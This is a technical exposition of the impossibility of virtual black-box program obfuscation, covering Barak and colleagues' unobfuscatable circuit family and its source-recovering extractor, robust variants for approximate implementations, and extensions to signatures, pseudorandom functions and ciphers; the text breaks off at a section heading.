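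Barak and colleagues describe D as an implementation of private-key "homomorphic encryption", with the quotation marks. In true fully homomorphic encryption, anyone can compute on encrypted data without the secret key. Brakerski defines it by an evaluation procedure Eval that satisfies

Dec(Eval(g, Enc(x))) = g(x)

for every efficiently computable function g and every input x. Eval may use public keys but not the secret key.

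Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978, when companies bought computing time on other people's mainframes. A customer could encrypt their data, have the mainframe's owner compute on it, and decrypt the result. Craig Gentry found the first solution in 2009, eight years after Barak and colleagues first published their proof.

Hom would be useless to such a customer. It decrypts its inputs, so either the customer would have to compute every gate themselves or the mainframe's owner would need the key. This doesn't matter in the impossibility proof, because D may contain the key. The lemma only requires D to hide α from people who can query D but don't have its code.

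Gentry's method also involves decryption, but in encrypted form. In a step called bootstrapping, the person doing the computation uses an encryption of the secret key to evaluate the decryption procedure homomorphically, without ever seeing the key or the data. Brakerski notes that using the technique in full requires the additional assumption that it is safe to publish an encryption of a secret key under its own public key. Hom does not require this assumption.

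There is evidence that true homomorphic encryption requires more than one-way functions. *Homomorphic Encryption* (Rothblum, 2011) showed how to turn any private-key scheme that lets people XOR encrypted bits into a public-key scheme, if the resulting ciphertexts don't grow with the number of bits combined. Cryptographers know no general way to build public-key encryption from one-way functions.

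In Rothblum's simpler construction, the public key consists of a random string and an encryption of each of its bits. To send a bit σ, the sender picks a random set of positions whose bits XOR to σ and combines the ciphertexts at those positions. The receiver decrypts the result with the private key.

Hom does not turn the standard scheme into a public-key scheme in this way, because the sender would need their own program for combining ciphertexts, and a program for Hom contains K. An obfuscator could have solved this problem. Barak and colleagues list homomorphic encryption among the hoped-for uses of obfuscation. One would write a program that decrypts, applies an operation and encrypts the result, then publish an obfuscated version.

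Lecturers now often teach the impossibility proof with true fully homomorphic encryption, which makes it shorter. Zhandry (2016), in *Notes for Lecture 2*, uses a circuit with three modes:

- Mode 0 outputs an encryption of α and the public operations for adding and multiplying encrypted bits.
- Mode 1 computes the point function C.
- Mode 2 outputs a secret bit γ if its input is an encryption of β.

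The reader gets the encryption of α from mode 0. They evaluate the code for mode 1 homomorphically on that encryption, without help from the program, and obtain an encryption of β. They then submit this to mode 2 and receive γ. They run the obfuscated program only twice, whereas with Hom they run it once for every gate. *Lecture 25* (Wichs and Kondi, 2017) gives a version without a mode selector, in which the circuit outputs the encryption of α on input 0.

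CPA security is enough for Zhandry's proof, because computing on the ciphertexts doesn't involve the secret key. The proof also assumes that fully homomorphic encryption exists. Zhandry removes this assumption by pointing out that a VBB obfuscator, together with one-way functions, would make possible the fully homomorphic encryption that the proof uses to defeat the obfuscator.

This argument proves that no VBB obfuscator for circuits exists. But unless fully homomorphic encryption exists, the argument does not produce a specific unobfuscatable family of circuits. Barak and colleagues use Hom to build such a family from any one-way function.

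## The complete family and the recovery of its source code

A reader who has the circuit D and any program for C can find α. In an unobfuscatable family, the extractor must recover the whole source, including the text of D, which an obfuscator may have scrambled. Barak and colleagues solved this by adding a third program that prints the original text of D on input α.

### Assembling the family

To draw a circuit from the family, choose three k-bit strings α, β and γ uniformly at random, then draw D for α and β. The source circuit is

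U = C#D#T,

where # joins the three programs with a selector. C is still the point function that outputs β on input α. T is a second point function with the same secret input:

T(x) = (D, γ) if x = α, and zeros otherwise.

Here (D, γ) is the description of D as a bit string, followed by γ. T contains a copy of D's text, but D contains nothing from T, so the definition isn't circular and the size of U stays polynomial in k. For k = 128, D has 16,514 input bits, and U has 16,516 because the selector adds two. C and T ignore the input bits they don't need.

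The string γ is the secret π(U), which has to look random even to a querier who is given it. Queriers can't find the other secrets either, but those wouldn't look random because a querier can check a candidate. They can check a candidate for α by sending it to C and seeing if the answer is non-zero. For β, they can encrypt the candidate's bits with Hom's constant operations and send the ciphertexts to B. But γ isn't used in any computation and appears only in T's output on α, so a querier who doesn't know α has nothing to compare it with.

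*Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) describes a version without T. That version is enough for a reader to tell C from the all-zero function, but recovering the source also requires T.

### The extractor

Suppose a reader has some circuit U′ that computes the same function as U. The extractor has five steps:

1. Fix the selector in U′ at each of its three values. This gives circuits C′, D′ and T′ that compute the same functions as C, D and T.
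2. Work through the gates of C′ on encrypted bits, using D′ to encrypt α, compute each gate and make the final check. Since C′(α) = β, the last reply is α.
3. Run C′ on α to get β.
4. Run T′ on α to get the description of D and γ.
5. Write out C from α and β, and T from α, D and γ, then join them to D.

C and T each have one standard form for given strings, so the result is U itself, bit for bit, and not just an equivalent circuit. In the earlier example with α = 10 and β = 01, suppose γ = 11. The six queries to D′ return 10. The reader then enters 10 into C′, which outputs 01, and into T′, which outputs the description of D followed by 11.

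The extractor is deterministic and succeeds on every implementation of every circuit in the family, even if β is all zeros. That is the one case in which the reader could not tell C from Z, but the extractor doesn't have to, because it only has to work on implementations of circuits in the family.

Reading off β, D and γ adds only two runs to the test of C′, so the extractor still takes about s² steps if U′ has s gates. For a million gates, that is about 10^12 gate evaluations, or about 17 minutes on a computer that evaluates a billion gates per second. An obfuscator can delay the extractor by adding gates, but making the program ten times as large slows the extractor only a hundredfold and also makes the program ten times as slow for ordinary users.

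An implementation could also be shorter than the source, which might leave the extractor too little time to write the source out. Barak and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a circuit's size exceeds its number of input bits. In this family, the number of input bits is polynomially related to the length of the source, so time polynomial in the size of U′ is always enough.

### Running the code without understanding it

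The extractor uses the gates of only one of the three parts, C′. Barak and colleagues note that it treats D′ and T′ as black boxes, choosing their inputs and looking at their outputs, and that only its queries to D′ depend on the gates of C′.

Even with C′, the extractor does no analysis. For each gate, it looks up the type and the incoming wires and passes the ciphertexts on those wires to D′, which returns only ciphertexts, so the extractor never sees the bit on any wire. It doesn't work out what the gate is for, where the circuit stores α or which gates are decoys. Obfuscation therefore doesn't stop the extractor by making the circuit harder to understand, and a confusing layout takes no longer to process than a clear one with the same number of gates.

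The extractor's design relies on knowing that circuits in the family have three parts, what each part does and which one prints the source. The same procedure would generally produce meaningless output on an unrelated program. The construction therefore shows how to recover one particular kind of secret from any code for these circuits, however unreadable, but it isn't a general method for finding secrets in programs.

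### Why γ looks random to a querier

Suppose an efficient querier S can query U and also receives a string that is either γ or an unrelated random string z. S can't distinguish the two cases, and the proof has two steps.

The first shows that S almost never sends α to C or T. Let p be the probability that it does, and let q be the largest number of queries it makes to these two parts. Someone who can query only D could then use S to search for α:

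1. They choose a random k-bit string and give it to S in place of γ.
2. They pass S's queries to D on to the real D, and answer all its queries to C and T with zeros.
3. They pick one of S's queries to C and T at random and output it.

Until S first sends α, zeros are the correct answers, so S behaves as it would with U. It therefore sends α with probability p, and the randomly picked query is α with probability at least p/q. By the secrecy property of D, nobody who can only query D finds α with more than negligible probability, so p must be negligible too. For example, if the probability of finding α is at most 2^−88 and S makes 2^40 queries, p is at most 2^−48.

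In the second step, we replace the γ inside T with a new random string γ′, but still give S the old γ. S can notice the change only by sending α to T, so its probability of outputting 1 changes by at most p. The string that S holds now has no connection with the circuit, which is exactly the situation of a querier who received z. Therefore

|Pr[S^U(γ) = 1] − Pr[S^U(z) = 1]| ≤ p,

as the unlearnability condition requires. Together with the extractor, this proves that an unobfuscatable circuit ensemble exists if one-way functions do.

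### A shortage of time, not of information

The proof applies only to efficient queriers. As with D alone, someone with unlimited computing power could find the key from 200 encryptions of 0 and use it to decrypt the 128 bits of α. One query to C and one to T would then give them β, D and γ, and so the entire source of U. The whole attack would take 330 queries.

The answers to 330 queries almost always determine the secret. An efficient querier can collect them quickly but can't try all 2^128 keys, a search that someone with the code doesn't need. With the original pair of programs, the answers contained almost no information about α and β until the first non-zero one, so computing power didn't help. In the complete family, the answers do contain the information, and the querier lacks only the time to work it out.

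### No obfuscator for circuits

The family rules out VBB obfuscation, because a reader of O(U) can run the extractor and output the first bit of γ, which no simulator can reliably guess. Barak and colleagues also prove this directly, without T or γ, by comparing F = C#D with G = Z#D, where Z outputs zeros on every input.

The reader, A, splits the obfuscated circuit in two, tests the first part with the help of the second, and outputs 1 if it passes. C fails this test only if β is all zeros, and Z always fails it, so

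Pr[A(O(F)) = 1] = 1 − 2^−k, and Pr[A(O(G)) = 1] = 0.

A simulator can tell F from G only by sending α to the first part, so its own two probabilities differ by a negligible amount, neg(k). If O satisfied the VBB condition with a negligible error ε, each of A's probabilities would be within ε of the simulator's. Then

1 − 2^−k ≤ neg(k) + 2ε,

which is false for large k. Therefore, if one-way functions exist, no circuit obfuscator does.

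The direct proof also covers a definition that appears slightly weaker than VBB. This definition requires only that if a reader can distinguish two obfuscated circuits, some querier can distinguish the originals about as well. Here the reader's advantage is 1 − 2^−k and every efficient querier's is negligible.

### Removing the assumption for efficient obfuscators

If an obfuscator runs in polynomial time, there is no need to assume that one-way functions exist, because the obfuscator itself would provide one. Barak and colleagues prove this with a point function that hides a single bit b:

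C_{α,b}(x) = b if x = α, and 0 otherwise.

Let r be the obfuscator's coin tosses, and define

f(α, b, r) = O(C_{α,b}; r),

so that the output of f is the text of the obfuscated program. This is easy to compute if O is efficient. To see that it is hard to invert, first consider someone who can only query C_{α,b} for random α and b. They almost certainly see nothing but zeros, so they guess b correctly with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount. If O satisfies the VBB condition, someone with the obfuscated text can do no better.

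But anyone who inverted f would learn b. The program outputs 1 on some input if b = 1 and always outputs 0 if b = 0, so every triple (α, b, r) that produces the same text contains the same b. Someone who could invert f with probability p could read b from the result when they succeeded and guess at random when they failed. They would be right with probability 1/2 + p/2, so p must be negligible, and f is one-way.

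An efficient circuit obfuscator would thus imply that one-way functions exist, and these would imply that no circuit obfuscator exists. Efficient circuit obfuscators are therefore impossible, without any unproved assumption. The argument doesn't extend to obfuscators that take longer than polynomial time, because f would no longer be easy to compute. For those, the impossibility proof still assumes that one-way functions exist.

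### What the family rules out

As Barak and colleagues point out, the result also applies to obfuscators with a much easier task. The obfuscator may search for centuries for the most confusing circuit that computes U, and it may reveal everything about U except the first bit of γ. Its designer may know in advance that this extractor will be the only attacker, and may study the extractor's code. None of this helps, because the extractor works on every circuit that computes U. The result even rules out obfuscators that succeed on only a nonnegligible fraction of the circuits in the family.

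The last case needs care when the secret is a single bit, because a simulator that always answers 1 would match the reader on the half of the family for which that bit is 1. Asking about more bits avoids this problem. Suppose an obfuscator met the VBB condition on one circuit in a thousand. For each of the first 20 bits of γ, there would be a simulator that almost always got the bit right on those circuits. A querier who ran all 20 simulators would guess all 20 bits correctly at least about one time in a thousand, whereas the rate should be about one in a million for a string that looks random.

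### Circuits with sealed gates

The extractor needs D to compute every gate of C′ on encrypted bits. To find out how much the proof depends on this, Barak and colleagues considered an oracle, a component that everyone can use without seeing how it works. Circuits may contain gates that call the oracle, and obfuscators, readers and simulators may call it too. A theorem relativizes if it remains true whatever the oracle computes.

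The impossibility results for pairs of programs and for Turing machines relativize, because their proofs only run one program on another, and a program with sealed gates still runs. The result for single circuits does not. Barak and colleagues constructed an oracle that makes efficient circuit obfuscators possible. For circuits with n-bit descriptions, it offers two operations:

- Label(C, r) takes a circuit C and n random bits r, and returns a label of 6n bits. The labels are random, and no two pairs (C, r) share one.
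- Run(x, y) returns C(y) if x is a label of some circuit C, and an error symbol otherwise.

To obfuscate C, one gets a label x for it and publishes a small circuit that sends (x, y) to Run on every input y. The published circuit works like C, but its only content is a random-looking label. A simulator can imitate this by giving the reader a random string as a fake label. When the reader sends the fake label to Run, the simulator queries C for the answer. If the reader sends a label they made themselves, the simulator already has a record of which circuit it belongs to and can evaluate that circuit. The reader has almost no chance of guessing any other valid label, because only 2^(2n) of the 2^(6n) possible strings are labels, which for n = 100 gives a chance of 2^(−400) per guess.

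If someone obfuscates C#D in this way, the extractor cannot evaluate the gate that calls Run. To compute this gate on an encrypted input, D would have to decrypt the input and call Run itself. But Barak and colleagues stipulate that a circuit with an n-bit description can send the oracle at most n bits, and a call to Run for a circuit of that length takes 7n bits. Since D is part of the circuit that the label stands for, it is always too small to make the call. The first version of D was similarly too narrow to read a circuit that contained it.

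Barak and colleagues describe an exception, which they call bounded relativization, in which the oracle has a fixed input length ℓ and the circuits to be obfuscated may be larger than ℓ. The designer of the family can then give Hom an extra operation that decrypts ℓ ciphertexts, sends the bits to the oracle and encrypts the answer. For k = 128 and ℓ = 256, such a query contains 256 × 129 = 33,024 bits of ciphertext, twice as many as a query to B. The extractor then works again and the impossibility theorem holds, because D can now call the oracle.

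*The Pseudorandom Oracle Model and Ideal Obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a sealed component that the obfuscated programs can call but the original programs can't. The component stores keys for a pseudorandom function. Anyone can submit a key and get a handle for it. The handle lets anyone who has it evaluate the function through the component, but doesn't reveal the key. The construction also assumes functional encryption, in which the holder of a key for a function g can learn g(x) from an encryption of x, but nothing else about x.

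From these ingredients, Jain and colleagues build an obfuscator that satisfies a stronger condition than VBB. A simulator that imitates the component and has only query access to the original program can produce a fake obfuscated program that nobody can efficiently tell from the real one. They mention hardware tokens as one way to interpret the component.

Jain and colleagues also suggest replacing the component with a standard hash function such as SHA-3, whose code is public. The obfuscated program is then an ordinary circuit with no sealed gates, so if the original program was U, the extractor recovers its source. They therefore expect such obfuscation to be secure only for "natural" programs, and describe the 2001 counterexamples as contrived, "self-eating" programs.

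Cryptographers still design protocols on this basis. *How To Track Qubits Through Space and Time* (2026) proves its protocols secure in a model where anyone can obfuscate any efficiently computable function so that others can only query it. Using such a protocol in practice would mean replacing the ideal obfuscator with indistinguishability obfuscation, which only hides which of two equally large programs for the same function was obfuscated. The paper says this step may have no formal proof, but calls it a reasonable heuristic if the protocol does not need to obfuscate the contrived functions of Barak and colleagues.

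## Implementations that make mistakes

The extractor recovers the source from any circuit that computes U exactly. This guarantee doesn't cover an obfuscator that occasionally introduces an error, and many users would accept a rare error to get a program that nobody can reverse-engineer. Whether the source stays hidden depends on where the errors may occur.

### Errors that depend on the obfuscator's coin tosses

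A definition of "approximately correct" can easily be too loose. For example, nobody without the signing key can find an input that a digital signature checker accepts. A program that rejects everything therefore agrees with the checker on every input an outsider is likely to try, but it is useless for checking signatures. Barak and colleagues therefore looked for a definition under which the obfuscated program can replace the original in any application.

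They treat the obfuscated program as a random circuit C′, because it depends on the obfuscator's coin tosses. C′ is an ε-approximate implementation of f if every input x satisfies

Pr[C′(x) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability is over the choice of C′. If ε is 10^−12, then for any given signature, the obfuscator has at most one chance in a trillion of producing a program that gets it wrong. The program that rejects everything doesn't qualify, because it is certain to be wrong on every valid signature.

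In a strongly unobfuscatable ensemble, the extractor A must also work on approximate implementations. There must be a polynomial p such that, for every C in the family and every ε-approximate implementation C′ of its function,

Pr[A(C′) = C] ≥ 1 − ε·p(k).

Barak and colleagues proved that such ensembles exist if one-way functions do, but they had to change both the family and the extractor.

### How one wrong reply defeats the basic extractor

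The obfuscator has the source of U, including D's keys, and may be designed with knowledge of how the extractor works. It can therefore predict every query the extractor will make and produce a program that answers one of them incorrectly.

The definition would rule this out if that query were the same in every obfuscated program, because the program would then always be wrong on one particular input. But the queries to Hom depend on the gates of C′, and the obfuscator can choose the gates at random. For example, it could run one wire of C through 100 pairs of gates, where each pair either copies the bit twice or inverts it twice. This gives 2^100 versions of C that all compute the same function. D derives its coin tosses from the query, so each choice changes the ciphertexts on the rest of the wire, and the query for the last of these gates is different in practically every version.

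The obfuscator picks a version, works out this last query and makes D return an encryption of the wrong bit for it. D answers any fixed input wrongly with a probability of only about 2^−100, since the obfuscator would have to pick the version that matches that input. But the extractor always sends the one query that its copy of the program answers wrongly, which corrupts the rest of the evaluation.

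### Letting the caller randomize the queries

The obfuscator could not plan such an error if the extractor replaced the ciphertexts in each query with new random encryptions of the same bits. The gates of C′ would then affect only the two bits in the query and the operation it requests, which have 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 possible combinations.

Suppose we draw one random query for each of the 64 combinations before the obfuscator tosses its coins. Each query gets a wrong reply with probability at most ε, so the probability that at least one does is at most 64ε. The extractor's query is distributed like one of these, so it gets a wrong reply with probability at most 64ε, even if the obfuscator arranges the gates to produce the worst combination.

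To make this possible, Barak and colleagues add a random string r, chosen by the caller, to each query to Hom. Hom can't use r directly as the randomness of the encryption, because a querier could then find out the bits of α. Instead, it puts r through the pseudorandom function along with the rest of the query:

Hom(c, d, ⊙, r) = Enc_K(Dec_K(c) ⊙ Dec_K(d); f_K′(c, d, ⊙, r)).

The output of f_K′ looks random to someone who can only query the function. But the obfuscator knows K′, and an ordinary PRF is not guaranteed to be secure against someone who knows the key. For example, its outputs might hardly depend on r.

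Barak and colleagues therefore use what they call an invoker-randomizable PRF, one that the caller can randomize. It must be pseudorandom and must also satisfy a second condition: for every key K′ and every x, if r is uniformly random, then so is f_K′(x, r). They build it from an ordinary PRF g and a family of pseudorandom permutations p_S, which are keyed functions that look random and never send two inputs to the same output:

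f_K′(x, r) = p_S(r), where S = g_K′(x).

A fixed x also fixes the key S. Since p_S only rearranges the n-bit strings, a uniformly random r gives a uniformly random output, even for someone who knows every key. To a querier without K′, each new x seems to select a new random permutation. The querier could tell a permutation from a random function only by noticing that its outputs never repeat. With 128-bit strings and 2^40 queries, a random function would repeat an output with probability only about 2^−49. Pseudorandom permutations exist if one-way functions do, so the construction needs no further assumption.

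Every correct reply from Hom is now a random encryption of the right bit, so the next query that uses it is random too. The last query, to B, contains a random encryption of β and fails with probability at most ε. The extractor's queries to E and T don't depend on the gates of C′, so each also fails with probability at most ε. Adding up these probabilities shows that the extractor succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε·p(k), where p(k) is roughly 64 times the number of gates.

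For a circuit with a million gates and ε = 10^−12, the extractor fails with probability at most about 6.4 × 10^−5. If ε is 10^−6, the bound is above 1, so it provides no guarantee. The theorem is therefore useful only when the error rate is small compared with one over the size of the program.

### Fixed programs that are right on most inputs

Barak and colleagues left open another kind of approximation, in which a single fixed program agrees with the function on most random inputs. Any program that someone has written, compiled or trained is fixed in this sense.

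Their own definition implies this kind of agreement. An ε-approximate implementation is wrong on average on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so the probability that it is wrong on more than a fraction √ε is at most √ε. For example, if ε is 0.0001, the program has at least a 99% chance of being right on at least 99% of inputs. The reverse is false, because a fixed program that is right on 99% of inputs can be wrong every time on an input that matters.

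In the original family, the inputs that matter are rare. Someone with the source of U could replace γ with zeros in T. The new program would differ from U only when T receives α, which is one of 2^k possible strings. Nothing in it would depend on γ, so no extractor could recover γ, even with unlimited time. To remain unobfuscatable under this kind of approximation, a family must spread its secret over a large share of its inputs.

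No family of functions stays unobfuscatable if the program may be wrong on half of all inputs. A program could compute one function of the family on half of the inputs and another on the other half. It would agree with each on at least half of all inputs, so nobody could tell which of the two it was meant to compute.

### Extraction from a program that is barely right

Bitansky and Paneth (2012), in *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography*, showed that extraction is possible almost all the way down to this limit. Their paper appeared at the STOC conference in 2013. It constructs families of robust unobfuscatable functions under two different assumptions:

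- If trapdoor permutations exist, there are families that nobody can obfuscate even if the obfuscated program agrees with the original on only slightly more than half of all inputs. A trapdoor permutation is a one-to-one function that is easy to compute and hard to invert, except for someone who holds a secret.
- If only one-way functions exist, there are families that nobody can obfuscate even if the program refuses to answer with probability close to 1. The answers it does give must be correct.

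A program of the second kind may agree with the function on far fewer than half of the inputs. The example with two functions doesn't apply to it, because the program in that example gives wrong answers for both functions.

*On Obfuscation with Random Oracles* (Canetti, Kalai and Paneth, 2015) states the first result precisely. Queries to a randomly chosen function in the family reveal nothing about its key, but anyone can recover the whole key from the code of any program that agrees with the function on a fraction 1/2 + ε of inputs, where ε can be as small as one over a polynomial.

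Suppose an obfuscator's programs agree with the original on a fraction 1/2 + ε of inputs only on average over its coin tosses. With probability at least ε/2, it still produces a program that agrees on at least a fraction 1/2 + ε/2 of inputs. That program's code reveals the key, which is enough to contradict VBB. For example, if the average agreement is 60%, at least 1 in 20 obfuscated programs agrees with the original on at least 55% of inputs.

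*Public-Key Watermarking Schemes for Pseudorandom Functions* (Yang, Yu and colleagues) describes Bitansky and Paneth's function as a random-self-reducible version of the 2001 construction, meaning that one can work out its value at a particular point from its values at random points. An obfuscator therefore gains nothing by making the program wrong at a few chosen inputs, because the extractor doesn't depend on any of them.

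The extractor also needs a verification key, which the function includes in every output. If a program is right on more than half of its inputs, the true key appears in more than half of its outputs, so the extractor can identify the key by sampling. With the key, it can recognize a wrong answer and treat it like a refusal, discarding it and sending another random version of the same query.

### A secret spread over random inputs

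Yang and colleagues wanted a robust unobfuscatable function that is also a pseudorandom function (PRF). They could not include a verification key in every output, because the outputs would no longer look random. Their 2022 solution shows how an extractor can use only random inputs.

Their function has a secret s, two random strings α and β, a PRF F_K and a fully homomorphic encryption scheme. An input consists of a mode, a string x and a ciphertext c:

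- Mode 0 returns an encryption of α.
- Mode 1 returns F_K(x, c).
- Mode 2 returns F_K(x ⊕ α, c) ⊕ β.
- Mode 3 returns F_K(x ⊕ Dec(c) ⊕ β, c) ⊕ s.

None of the modes has a special input at which it suddenly reveals a secret. The string β, for example, is the difference between a mode 1 output and a mode 2 output, at two inputs that are α apart. Someone who has a program P for the function can recover s as follows:

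1. Run P in mode 0 on a random input to get an encryption of α.
2. Choose x and c at random and run P in mode 1 to get y = F_K(x, c).
3. Evaluate the code of P homomorphically on the encryption of α, to compute mode 2 at (x ⊕ α, c) and XOR the result with y. Since x ⊕ α ⊕ α = x, this gives an encryption of β.
4. Choose a random string t and turn the encryption of β into a new random encryption c* of β ⊕ t.
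5. Choose another random x and run P in mode 3 on (x, c*). The two copies of β cancel, so the output is F_K(x ⊕ t, c*) ⊕ s.
6. Run P in mode 1 on (x ⊕ t, c*) to get F_K(x ⊕ t, c*). XOR this with the previous output to get s.

Someone who can only query the function can't carry out step 3, because they have no code to evaluate on the encrypted α. Unless they already know α, β or an encryption of β, they can't make two modes use F_K at the same point, so all the outputs look random and unrelated.

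Each input that the extractor uses looks random on its own, even to a program that contains the decryption key. A program that is wrong on a small fraction of inputs is therefore unlikely to be wrong on these. Yang and colleagues had to design a special encryption scheme to make c* look random to such a program.

For larger error rates, the extractor repeats each stage many times and takes the majority result. If a program is wrong on a fraction δ of all inputs, in the worst case all its errors fall in two modes that the extractor uses together. Each mode has a quarter of the inputs, so the two replies contain an error with probability at most 4δ. The majority is right if this probability is below 1/2, so δ must be below 1/8. A modified version tolerates almost 1/6, so the program must be right on more than about 83% of inputs. With Bitansky and Paneth's functions, the program must be right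 on only slightly more than 50% of inputs, but those functions don't look random to a querier.

Yang and colleagues also give a version that needs only one-way functions. It replaces homomorphic encryption with a fifth mode that computes gates on encrypted bits, as Hom does. The extractor has to evaluate P gate by gate and can't check the replies. Taking majorities at every gate would require a number of tests exponential in the size of P, so this version tolerates errors on only a negligible fraction of inputs.

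Robust unobfuscatable functions can be used to watermark pseudorandom functions (PRFs), which means embedding in a program a mark that nobody can remove without noticeably changing what the program does. Finding the mark requires a hint about the program's key, so the marked program includes a robust unobfuscatable PRF whose secret is the hint. Anyone who has the code can extract the hint and check for the mark, even if someone has altered the program on some inputs. Someone who can only query the program still sees only random-looking outputs.

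### Zero-knowledge proofs that use the adversary's code

*From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2012) uses unobfuscatable functions to build zero-knowledge protocols that remain sound even if a cheating prover can reset the verifier, for example by cutting the power to a smart card. To show that a protocol reveals nothing beyond the truth of a statement, cryptographers describe a simulator that can produce the verifier's side of the conversation without knowing a proof. Here the simulator has to use the verifier's code. If it only needed to interact with the verifier and rewind it, a cheating prover could do the same and convince the verifier of false statements. In the protocol, the verifier chooses an unobfuscatable function with a secret key and lets the prover learn the function's value at one input. The prover then shows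 that either the statement is true or they know the key, without revealing which. A cheating prover who resets the verifier can learn the function's value at more inputs, but these values don't reveal the key. The simulator can turn the verifier's code into a program for the function and extract the key from that program.

A dishonest verifier may break off the conversation, but it can't give a wrong value undetected, because it has to prove each of its steps correct. Its code thus resembles a program that sometimes refuses to answer but makes no mistakes. The 2012 protocol assumed oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of two messages and the sender doesn't learn which. Bitansky and Paneth used robust families to reduce this assumption to one-way functions. Conversely, *On Non-Black-Box Simulation and the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2015)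 shows how to turn any zero-knowledge protocol that is sound against resets into a family of functions that nobody can obfuscate.

### Obfuscators that use a random oracle

Robust families also settle whether programs can be obfuscated with the help of a random oracle, which is a random function that everyone can query but nobody has the code for. If obfuscated programs may call the oracle but the original programs may not, the 2001 extractor fails, because D is part of the original program and can't compute an oracle gate on encrypted bits.

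Canetti and colleagues get around this by removing the oracle from the obfuscated program, at the cost of a few errors:

1. They run the obfuscator and answer its oracle queries with random strings.
2. They run the obfuscated program on many random inputs, with oracle answers consistent with step 1, and record every query and answer that occurs.
3. They attach this record to the program, which uses random strings to answer any query that isn't in the record.

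Attaching the answers from step 1 would make the program as accurate as the original, but might reveal its source. The record from step 2 is safe, because anyone with the obfuscated program and the oracle could produce a similar one. The program can go wrong only if an input leads to a query that the obfuscator made in step 1 but no test run made. If the program has size |C| and the obfuscator makes ℓ queries, |C|·ℓ/δ test runs keep the additional error below δ, and this number is polynomial. For a program of size one million, an obfuscator that makes 1,000 queries and an additional error of 1%, it is 10^11.

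The result is an obfuscator that needs no oracle and is right on most inputs. If trapdoor permutations exist, Bitansky and Paneth's theorem rules out such an obfuscator, so a random oracle doesn't make general VBB obfuscation possible. The component in Jain and colleagues' positive result offers more than a random oracle because it issues handles for secret keys.

### Hiding from readers with unlimited time

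Statistical obfuscation, a different goal from VBB, must hide which of two programs for the same function was obfuscated, even from a reader with unlimited computing power. *Amplifying Randomized Encodings & Applications* (2025) shows that this is impossible even if the hiding may be far from perfect and the obfuscated program may be wrong almost half the time, with an error rate of up to 1/2 − 1/poly(N), where N is the size parameter and poly(N) a polynomial. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends NP, does not collapse to its third level.

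## Extension to ciphers, signatures and quantum implementations

The circuit U = C#D#T has no practical use. Barak and colleagues designed it to leak, and they call the family "somewhat contrived". Someone with a useful program to protect might therefore hope that obfuscation fails only for circuits like this one.

Limiting obfuscators to simple programs would not help much, because the family is only about as hard to compute as a pseudorandom function. If factoring is hard, even constant-depth threshold circuits can compute a version of the family. A class of programs too simple to contain the family also lacks many of the algorithms that cryptographers want to obfuscate. Limiting obfuscators to useful programs fails too, which Barak and colleagues showed by attaching U to signature schemes, pseudorandom functions and ciphers.

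### A signature scheme that gives up its key

In a digital signature scheme, the signer keeps a signing key SK secret and publishes a verification key. The signer computes a signature S_SK(m) on a message m, which anyone can check with the verification key. The scheme is secure if someone who can obtain signatures on messages of their choice still can't forge one on a new message.

Barak and colleagues take any secure scheme and draw a circuit U from the unobfuscatable family, with a secret γ as long as SK. The signer now outputs

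S′(m) = (S_SK(m), U(m), SK ⊕ γ).

The verifier checks the first part and ignores the other two. The third part is the same in every signature: the signing key SK, encrypted by XORing it with γ. If SK is 1011 and γ is 0110, every signature ends in 1101. Someone who sees only 1101 can't rule out any of the 16 possible keys, because each key would produce 1101 with a different γ.

Anyone with a program for S′, however scrambled, can find the key:

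1. Ignore the first and third parts of the output. What remains is a program for U.
2. Run the extractor on it to get the source of U, which contains γ.
3. Sign any message and XOR the third part of the signature with γ to get SK.

To see why queries don't reveal the key, suppose that someone who can only request signatures manages to forge one. Replace γ in the third part of each signature with an unrelated random string z. If this made the forger noticeably less successful, a tester could use the forger to distinguish γ from z. Given a string w and query access to U, the tester would generate a pair of signature keys, answer each request with (S_SK(m), U(m), SK ⊕ w), and check whether the forger succeeds. The unlearnability condition rules out such a test, so the forger must do about as well with z. But SK ⊕ z is a random string and U is unrelated to SK, so the forger could generate both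 extra parts alone and forge signatures in the original scheme. This contradicts the security of that scheme.

The strong form of the unlearnability condition matters here because, if γ were merely hard to find, SK ⊕ γ might still reveal something about SK.

The modified scheme meets the standard definition of security, but that definition covers only what a forger can do with signatures. It does not guarantee that an obfuscated program containing the key is safe to give away.

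### Pseudorandom functions and ciphers

A querier can easily tell U from a random table, because C and T output zeros almost everywhere. Barak and colleagues turn the family into pseudorandom functions by replacing these zeros, and those B returns, with the values of an ordinary PRF. The ciphertexts from E and Hom already look random. The extractor still works, since C still maps α to β and T still reveals the source on input α. The same functions can serve as message authentication codes, which let two people who share a key detect altered messages.

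Encryption requires more care because a secure scheme has to toss coins for each message. One could treat the coins as part of the input, but then a trivial example would count as unobfuscatable. Take any secure scheme Enc′ and let

Enc_SK(m; r₁, r₂) = (Enc′_SK(m; r₁), r₂ ⊕ SK).

The second part hides SK as long as r₂ is random, but anyone who can choose r₂ can set it to zeros and read the key. Since queries alone reveal the key, this scheme can't show whether having the code reveals anything more. Barak and colleagues therefore let an implementation be any circuit that generates its own randomness and, for each message, produces ciphertexts with the right probabilities.

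Barak and colleagues' scheme encrypts m as (Enc_SK(m), U\*(m), SK ⊕ γ), where U\* is a version of U in which E and Hom toss coins instead of computing them from the query. An obfuscated program for this scheme may contain gates that toss coins. The extractor chooses these coins itself, which leaves an ordinary circuit. The scheme would be insecure if U\*(m) revealed m. They argue that U\* hides all but a negligible fraction of messages, and that the exceptions depend on α, β and D's key, all of which are secret.

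This shows that Diffie and Hellman's plan to get public-key encryption by publishing an obfuscated private-key encryption program can't work in general. With the scheme above, anyone who received the program could extract SK and decrypt everything. Weakening the definition of obfuscation doesn't help, because the extractor works on every program for the scheme. Public-key encryption is still possible, but the designer has to build the scheme so that its encryption program is safe to publish.

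None of these results needs a new assumption. If secure signature schemes, pseudorandom functions or private-key ciphers exist, then one-way functions exist, which implies that unobfuscatable versions of all three exist too.

### Replacing a random oracle

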